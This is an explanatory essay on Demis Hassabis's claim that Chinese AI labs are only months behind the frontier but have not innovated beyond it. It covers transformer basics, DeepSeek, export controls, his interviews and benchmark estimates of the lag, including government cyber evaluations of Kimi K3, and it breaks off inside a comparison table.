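# Demis Hassabis's argument that Chinese AI labs catch up to the frontier but have not innovated beyond it

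## Background: Hassabis, the Chinese labs and how language models are built

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said on a podcast from the American broadcaster CNBC that Chinese AI models were perhaps only "a matter of months" behind the leading Western ones (investingLive, 2026). He added that Chinese companies had yet to show that they could innovate beyond the frontier. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer whose models are at or near it. One can accept his claim about how quickly Chinese companies catch up without accepting his claim about invention, or the reverse.

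### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in January 2014. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize Dialogue* describes as the first program to beat the world champion at the board game Go. It then built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented the second version in 2020, and scientists have since used it to predict the structure of virtually all known proteins. Hassabis received a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis*. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which builds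 the Gemini models.

Hassabis ran a direct competitor of the Chinese labs he was assessing, so he had a commercial reason to rate them low, although he thought they were closer to the frontier than many people did at the time. He had also spent most of his career working on scientific firsts, and he held the labs to that standard.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis handed over the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the lab and developing Gemini. In his memo to staff, included in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, felt "close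 at hand", and that he wanted time for the larger questions it raises.

Outsiders were more critical of the change. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that Google's next flagship model was months late and that the lab had lost Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI. Google did not connect the reshuffle with the delays. Among the reactions in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* was that of Dan Shipper, who heads the subscription service Every. He thought that Google needed to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about new directions in basic research, even where they mattered less to current competition. If Shipper is right, Hassabis preferred invention to catching up at his own company too.

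### The transformer and attention

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that developers set through training rather than by hand. A model often has hundreds of billions of them.

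Almost all of today's leading models use a neural network design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. All eight authors did the work at Google. Every lab in the dispute builds on the transformer, and Hassabis uses it as his example of the kind of invention he has in mind.

Before 2017 the best language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The calculation for the tenth word has to wait for the ninth, which made it hard to split the work among the many small processors in a modern chip. Information from early words could also be lost over the many steps before it reached later ones.

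The transformer drops the running summary and relies on attention, which lets each word draw directly on the other words in the text. Take the sentence "The pump failed because its seal had cracked", and suppose that the model is processing the word "its". The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. For each word the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what the word needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it passes on.
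2. The model multiplies the query for "its" with the key of each word it may look at, which gives one score per word. In a trained model "pump" should score high.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The model adds up the values in proportion to those weights. If "pump" has a weight of 0.8, the new representation of "its" consists mostly of information about the pump.

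Vaswani and colleagues wrote all of this in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are tables containing the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d_k is the length of each query. Dividing by the square root of d_k stops the scores from growing with that length. Very large scores would put almost all the weight on one word, and training could then barely adjust the model. A transformer runs several of these calculations in parallel (eight in the original) and stacks many layers of them. When a model writes text, it bases each word only on the words before it.

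Because the model doesn't have to process words one at a time during training, a chip can process a whole passage at once. The larger of the 2017 models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones, and took less computation to train than most of them. The more lasting consequence was that labs could build far larger models and train them on thousands of chips at once.

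Attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts, however. The model compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. While writing, the model also has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier words in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. For long texts, this cache takes up a lot of room and slows the model down. Much of the Chinese design work that critics cite against Hassabis is meant to reduce either the number of comparisons or the burden of the cache.

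A mixture-of-experts design also saves computation by running only a few of a model's many sub-networks for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### From raw text to a finished model

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a very large collection of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 chips. The largest developers use far more hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch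 at hundreds of millions of dollars. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power available for training models, running them and doing experiments.

Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since the web is full of lists of them. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. Developers first train it to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely.

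The reward can come from human judgements of which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply it by checking whether the number is right or the code passes its tests. These automatic rewards have been central to reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more data. On the face of it, this should help developers with fewer chips. Post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, although reasoning models need considerably more.

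Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model gains much of the original's skill at a small fraction of the cost. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities quickly once a developer has reached them.

A company can keep a trained model's weights (its learned parameters) private and sell access over the internet, as Google does with Gemini, or it can publish them. Anyone can download and run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and can study and adapt it in ways that a closed model does not allow.

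### The Chinese developers

Five Chinese developers come up repeatedly in the debate over Hassabis's claim.

- DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou with roots in the hedge fund High-Flyer. It made the V3 and R1 models.
- Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and its Qwen team develops a large family of models under that name.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
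- Zhipu, also in Beijing, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models.

Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI research from their large existing businesses, but start-ups such as Moonshot cannot. A claim about what "Chinese labs" can afford to attempt may therefore be true of Moonshot but not of ByteDance.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the market shock of January 2025

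Most people outside the field first heard of these companies through DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. The company published the weights, along with several smaller models distilled from R1, and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1.

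Western executives had been assuming a comfortable lead. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that same week, Alphabet president Ruth Porat said "we're probably a year-plus ahead in models" but added that the outcome was not a foregone conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025).

Press reports that DeepSeek's model had cost $5.6 million to train alarmed investors. The number came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published some weeks earlier, and covers only the final training of V3, which took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report makes clear that the number excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that performed no better than V3, took about eleven times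 as many hours (30.84 million) on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Several researchers, including Hassabis, doubted DeepSeek's number.

On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares. They began to doubt that American companies needed their enormous orders of the best chips if a small company could get this close to the frontier with a few thousand second-rate ones. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost $593 billion of its market value that day, a fall of just under 17 per cent and the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street up to then, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1 per cent. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

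### What US export controls restrict

DeepSeek used H800s because it could not legally buy anything better. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip with slower connections to other chips, that complied with the rules at the time. A year later the US government tightened the rules to cover the H800.

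The chip controls therefore limit the quantity and quality of the compute that a Chinese lab can buy, but they don't stop its researchers from reading the 2017 transformer paper or any of the work that American labs have published since. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as evidence that such controls cannot entirely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that the controls make no difference. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that US authorities were investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls by buying chips through Singapore.

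## What Hassabis said and the steps of his argument

Hassabis made his argument in interviews over about a year, and in most of them China was one topic among many. He gave the fullest version on the CNBC podcast, but he first made parts of it in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Some of what people now attribute to him is their own inference.

### Paris, February 2025

On 10 February 2025, two weeks after the fall in Nvidia's shares, Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg Television at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He called the idea that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training, which the company had made clear.

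He also said that DeepSeek seemed "to have relied on some Western models to distill from", but he gave no specifics. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data in this way.

His later argument grew out of a remark about technique: "We don't see any new silver bullet technologies." He added that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", presumably meaning that its costs were about what one would expect as training got cheaper for everyone. He said Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model for the performance it gave, but Google didn't talk about it much. He offered no numbers, so nobody outside Google could check the comparison.

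### San Francisco, December 2025

By the end of the year Hassabis was talking about Chinese labs in general. In December people began to quote him as saying that they were good at "fast following", a business term for quickly reproducing what a leader has already shown to be possible. The phrase appears to come from his conversation with the journalist Mike Allen at the AI+ Summit, a conference that Axios held in San Francisco. Axios published its own report, *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025), on 4 December. (The photo caption there gives the date of the event as 4 November, which is probably a slip.)

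According to the summary in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, Hassabis put the lead over China at months rather than years. He thought the Chinese labs were excellent at fast following but had not shown any algorithmic innovation beyond the frontier.

In the same conversation, he estimated that artificial general intelligence would need "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" as well as larger models. This helps explain why he keeps using the transformer as his standard of comparison. If he is right, a lab that can only follow will have to wait for others to make those breakthroughs.

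### The CNBC podcast, 16 January 2026

CNBC released the first episode of its podcast *The Tech Download* on 16 January 2026. Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach interviewed Hassabis for it in London, according to *Google's AI Engine Room and the Race to AGI* (Stellar Moments, 2026), a summary of the episode. *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) quotes him at the greatest length.

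Hassabis said that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected a year or two earlier, and that the companies making them had shown they could catch up. He then asked whether those companies could "actually innovate something new, like a new transformer", that gets beyond the frontier, and answered, "I don't think that's been shown yet".

He then compared his lab, Google DeepMind, to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor. He said DeepMind encourages "exploratory innovation" as well as "scaling out what's known today". Scaling, he said, is already very difficult and takes world-class engineering, and "China definitely has that". He considers scientific invention a lot harder, "about 100 times harder" than copying. He gave no basis for the number and probably meant it figuratively.

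Gülen and TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) both report that Hassabis blamed the lack of Chinese breakthroughs on mindset more than on technological constraints. Stellar Moments quotes the phrase "mentality issue" and adds that he did not see chip export controls as the main bottleneck, given what DeepSeek had achieved without the best hardware. The coverage quotes him only briefly on this point, which makes it the vaguest part of his argument.

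Most headlines were about the small lag. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* proposed DeepSeek's next release as the test of his claim that China was only narrowly behind. Anyone who read only the headlines could have taken the interview as praise for the Chinese labs, but the critics who answered him later were mostly replying to what he said about invention.

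### Davos, 20 January 2026

Four days after the podcast came out, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos. This time he put a number on the lag, saying Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He named ByteDance as the most capable of them. He called the response to DeepSeek a year earlier "a massive overreaction in the West". He said some of DeepSeek's claims about how little compute it had used were exaggerated, because the company had relied on Western models and trained on their outputs. "It wasn't sort of de novo", he said, meaning it wasn't done from scratch. He repeated that Chinese companies had yet to show that they could "innovate beyond the frontier".

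His choice of ByteDance surprised people who thought of DeepSeek as China's leading lab. The technology writer Yu Dawei defended the choice in *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. Yu compares ByteDance to Google because it has enormous consumer products, including the Doubao assistant, which had passed 100 million daily users by December 2025. ByteDance had also started a long-term research programme called Seed Edge in January 2025 and, a month later, hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and had been a vice president of research at DeepMind. So Hassabis may have known more about ByteDance's research than about other Chinese labs' research.

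Many reports merge the two interviews and place everything at Davos. Telecomlive's *'China is moving incredibly fast,' Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis warns* says he made the "only months behind" remark at the Davos meeting on 15 January, but the meeting opened four days later. The mistake is easy to make because he did repeat the point about months at Davos, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) confirms. But the "new transformer" test, the "100 times" comparison and the reference to Bell Labs come from the podcast, while the six-month figure and the remarks on ByteDance come from the Bloomberg interview.

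### After January 2026

In February Hassabis told the BBC at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that the United States and the West were "slightly" ahead, but that it could be "only a matter of months" before China caught up. The Daily Ittefaq's *Google AI boss for urgent research to tackle AI threats* (2026) reprints the story. Taken literally, this goes further than his January statement that China was months behind, since a lab can stay six months behind for ten years if the leader keeps moving. But the BBC quoted only fragments, and TechCentral.ie had already turned his podcast remark about how far behind China was into a similar forecast, so he may have meant nothing new.

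In an interview from about April, *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he made a related argument about AI labs in general. He thought the leading three or four were starting to pull ahead, partly because their own coding and mathematics tools helped them build the next generation of models. He also thought existing ideas were becoming harder to improve on, so labs that could invent new algorithms would "start having a bigger advantage over the next few years". He expected open models to stay one step behind the frontier, since outsiders usually need about six months to work out and reimplement the leaders' ideas. Many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese by then, so this comes close to restating his view of the Chinese labs.

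Hassabis said little about invention in his other statements from these months. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April as counting "the Chinese labs" among those who will determine whether artificial general intelligence arrives safely, a story that was "still to be written". On 14 July he published a manifesto, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for an American standards body to test frontier models before release. The tests would apply to models "no matter their country of origin", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This suggests that he expected foreign labs to build such models, but not whether he expected those labs to lead or to follow.

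Two days later Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described America's lead as shrinking by the month, although the model had been available for only a few hours and Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Hassabis seems not to have commented on K3 in public, and there is no sign that he has explicitly repeated, changed or withdrawn his claim about Chinese invention since January. Three weeks after the release he handed over the running of his lab.

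I wouldn't read much into the silence. He had already granted that Chinese labs could get very close to the frontier, so a model that matched it would only change his estimate of the lag. He would have reason to revise his claim about invention if K3 contained an important idea that the leading labs lacked.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the statements amount to this:

1. Chinese labs are only months behind the frontier.
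2. They got there mainly by following, which means reproducing what the leading labs had already shown to be possible.
3. They have not yet shown that they can invent something new that goes beyond the frontier.
4. The main obstacle is mindset, more than chips or engineering talent.
5. The West will therefore keep an edge.

Hassabis said outright, and more than once, that the Chinese labs were close to the frontier, that they were followers, and that they had not yet produced the kind of invention he was looking for. He also gave mindset as the explanation, although this comes mostly from other people's paraphrases. It was listeners who concluded that the West will keep its edge.

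Hassabis accused DeepSeek specifically of training on the outputs of Western models. He said only that Chinese labs in general were fast followers, which could just mean that they read the published research and built good versions of what it describes, as every lab does. In the April interview he described how Google had pooled its researchers and computing power "to get back to the frontier". His own company had recently had to catch up, so a period of following doesn't show that a lab is unable to lead.

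Hassabis's standard for innovation beyond the frontier changed from one interview to the next. In Paris he was looking for a "silver bullet". In San Francisco, if TeamDay's summary is accurate, he wanted algorithmic innovation, and on the podcast his example was a new transformer. Some of these standards are much harder to meet than others. A more efficient way of computing attention is an algorithmic innovation if it works better than anything the leading labs have, but nobody would call it a new transformer. Much of the disagreement between Hassabis and his critics arises because they have different standards in mind.

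The Bloomberg interview gives the best idea of what Hassabis meant by mindset. He said that Google protects long-term exploratory research alongside work that will ship within three months, and that it would be "a mistake" to fund only research that quickly leads to products. On this reading, the mindset is a willingness to fund work that may lead nowhere. But that also takes money, and on the podcast he presented Google's wealth as the reason it could afford longer bets than AI start-ups could. He also said in April that compute was the biggest bottleneck for his own researchers, because a new idea has to be tested at a reasonable scale before anyone can trust it. The same shortage presumably matters at least as much to labs in Hangzhou or Beijing.

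Some readers may have picked up the idea of a lasting Western edge from other people's forecasts printed next to Hassabis's remarks. Gülen's article, for example, also quotes Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, who thought China was "probably at peak relative Chinese AI capability". His reason was superior American computing infrastructure, which is nearly the opposite of an explanation based on mindset. Yu also concluded that overtaking the American companies would remain a major challenge. Hassabis came closest to this idea in April, when he said that inventive labs would gain a bigger advantage, but he was not talking about countries.

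The conclusion also needs two premises that the first four steps don't supply. One is that further progress depends on new inventions. Hassabis leans towards this view, and at Davos he thought that fewer than five breakthroughs might still be missing. But he also gave a 50 per cent chance that transformers alone would be enough for artificial general intelligence, in which case nobody would need to invent a successor to them.

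The other premise is that the inventor keeps the benefit, but Google published the transformer and its competitors built their businesses on it. If followers need about six months to reproduce a new idea, an invention gives its inventor a lead of about that long, unless the inventor keeps it secret for longer. Western labs could then make every breakthrough and still never be far ahead. How much a permanent six-month lead matters depends on how fast the field is moving. It would matter a great deal if the leaders' models were doing most of the work of building their successors.

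### What he did not claim

Hassabis did not say that Chinese labs are incapable of invention. On the podcast he said they had not innovated beyond the frontier "yet", called doing so "very difficult", and credited China with the engineering he considers necessary for it. In the remarks that the press quoted, he compared kinds of laboratory and did not mention national character.

Hassabis's claim is about what Chinese labs had shown by January 2026. A Chinese breakthrough in 2027 would make it out of date but would not show that he had been wrong when he said it. To refute it, a critic has to point to something that already existed at the time, which is why so many of the replies are about published Chinese work from 2024 and 2025. The claim also gives little support for predicting what Chinese labs will do next, because they had been building large language models for only a few years and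 inventions on the scale of the transformer are rare everywhere.

### His interest in the matter

Hassabis runs a rival lab, so he had a particular reason to play down DeepSeek in Paris. The week before, Alphabet had announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Sun and Mackenzie. That spending would have been hard to defend if a small company could build an equally good model for $6 million. His comparison with Bell Labs also promoted Google DeepMind, since he named his own lab as the example of what Chinese labs lacked.

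He may still be right, but this is a reason to give little weight to his claims that are supported only by his word, such as those about Gemini's efficiency and his rivals' mindset.

His most self-interested claim is probably that Google made most of the discoveries the field depends on. He told Chang so at Davos, and in April he said that "about 90%" of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. His examples were AlphaGo, reinforcement learning and the transformer. He added that he would back Google to make any breakthroughs still missing. He didn't explain how he had counted, and the result depends on what one includes. For example, researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for decades before DeepMind existed, although DeepMind did much to show what it could achieve combined with large neural networks.

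If the number is roughly right, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and all the world's universities made the remaining tenth. By that count, most AI labs, including American ones, have not invented at the level Hassabis has in mind, and his contrast is less between China and the West than between Google and everyone else. This record also did not keep Google in front. By August 2026 it was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and both companies had built their models on Google's transformer.

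## Whether Chinese models are only months behind

Hassabis's estimate of six months was reasonable, though perhaps a little short. On one of the broadest indexes of AI ability, the best Chinese models were more than eight months behind the frontier at the end of 2025. The gap was quite different on other measures. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, one blogger calculated that it was about six weeks behind the frontier on one index and about five months behind on another.

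### How to measure a lag

The lag at a given level of performance is the time between when a leading lab first released a model that good and when a Chinese lab first did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score.

The lag is four months when measured against Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro but more than eight when measured against OpenAI's o3, though the two models came out only three weeks apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144 on 25 March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on 25 July. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and it scored just under 147. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released strong models between September and December, and all of them scored about 145. Epoch AI treats models within a point of each other as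 equal, but even by that standard no Chinese model had matched o3 by the middle of December, eight months after its release.

The lag varies because labs release models at intervals. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. Epoch AI therefore calculates the lag for each day and takes the average. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. American labs developed every model that led the index in those years.

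The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the Qwen3 model a range of about 142 to 148, which includes o3's score. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A six-point range therefore corresponds to about five months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means very little.

An index like this has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI and the US government both use a method from educational testing, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In the simplest version, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

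$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 per cent of the time. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, but the estimates still depend on which tests are included.

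### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

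CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only some of them are public. The table lists three of the models and the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Hard science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
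| OTIS-AIME-2025 (public) | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek's model is close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests and beats it in mathematics, but it is far behind on the last two tests. One likely reason is tuning to the public tests. Once a test is public, its problems can end up in the training data, and a developer can also train a model on similar problems until the score goes up. Both are harder with a test the developer has never seen.

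Tuning may not explain all of the difference. The leading models get almost everything right on the mathematics test, so it can't separate them, whereas PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are harder. CAISI is part of a government that would like China to be behind, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. For general ability, a gap of eight months is probably closer to the truth than two.

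Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, two other Chinese models from that spring, performed about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It thought that the Chinese labs were now much closer to one another than to American labs. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a congressional committee that the top Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

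Some estimates of the lag are much smaller. On the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, one point more than Opus 4.6 had scored in February. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, took this to mean a lag of less than two months. Someone else in the same discussion, who had used both models for programming, found the difference "massive" and expected programmers in a blind test to strongly prefer Opus, but had no hard figures to support this.

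In cybersecurity the lag was shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 narrow tests of hacking skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated multi-step attacks.

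### Models that the labs have not released

All of these estimates count from a model's release, but labs have their models earlier than that. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. By December 2025, a full year after the announcement, Chinese labs still had not matched it.

The most important case in 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February, and it launched to a limited group of organisations on 7 April (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's researchers therefore had a model of that strength about three and a half months before the public.

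Chinese labs have unreleased models too, which partly offset the American ones. But scaling01 thinks that American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add a month to the delay before release, and that they were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026 because the legal position was unclear. If so, the gap between the labs' best models was larger than the gap between their released ones, though outsiders can't say by how much. The difference matters most to people who worry about AI speeding up AI research, since a lab can use a model for that research long before selling it.

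### Three replies from January 2026

At the same Davos meeting where Hassabis gave his six-month figure, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called the idea that China was behind a "fairy tale". Mistral competes with the American labs and publishes the weights of many of its models, so it benefits if people think the American lead is a myth. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thought China was level with the United States on models. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China, and export controls are easier to argue against if they have failed to hold China back.

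Both men claimed more about general ability than the evidence supported, since no Chinese model had matched o3 a few weeks earlier. But Mensch had a point about models with published weights, where China was clearly ahead. In 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and the July version of Qwen3 both scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's best open-weight model scored about 140. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers would probably have chosen a Chinese one. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model, though it still trailed the leading American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

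Richard Clode, who invests his clients' money in technology shares, said China was probably already at its peak relative to the United States. Unlike Mensch and Huang, he had made a prediction that the following months could test.

### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that CAISI had found DeepSeek eight months behind in April, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) cited analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI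 gap with U.S*, he thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and scaling01 points out that 24 of them test vision or agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), while none cover cybersecurity or long texts and there are no serious ones on mathematics. The results are evidence that K3 was about as good at coding as the leading American models, but they don't show that it was as good in general.

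K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so this index puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

Epoch AI's index gives a longer lag. From the first results, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5, with a likely range of 154 to 158. This puts K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in early February and early March, so the lag is between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3 placed lower on this index partly because it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

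K3's weakest results were in cybersecurity. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks that involve exploiting known faults in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while K3 never did. The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

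These tests were preliminary, and the testers turned off the American models' safeguards to see what they could do at their best. Even so, the gap is large, and it wouldn't be visible in the benchmarks Moonshot published.

One of the main estimates comes from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, which judged the gap from K3's release materials and early results.

| Source | Chinese models | Basis | Lag in months |
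|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model on each day, 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some not public | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI interprets them | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
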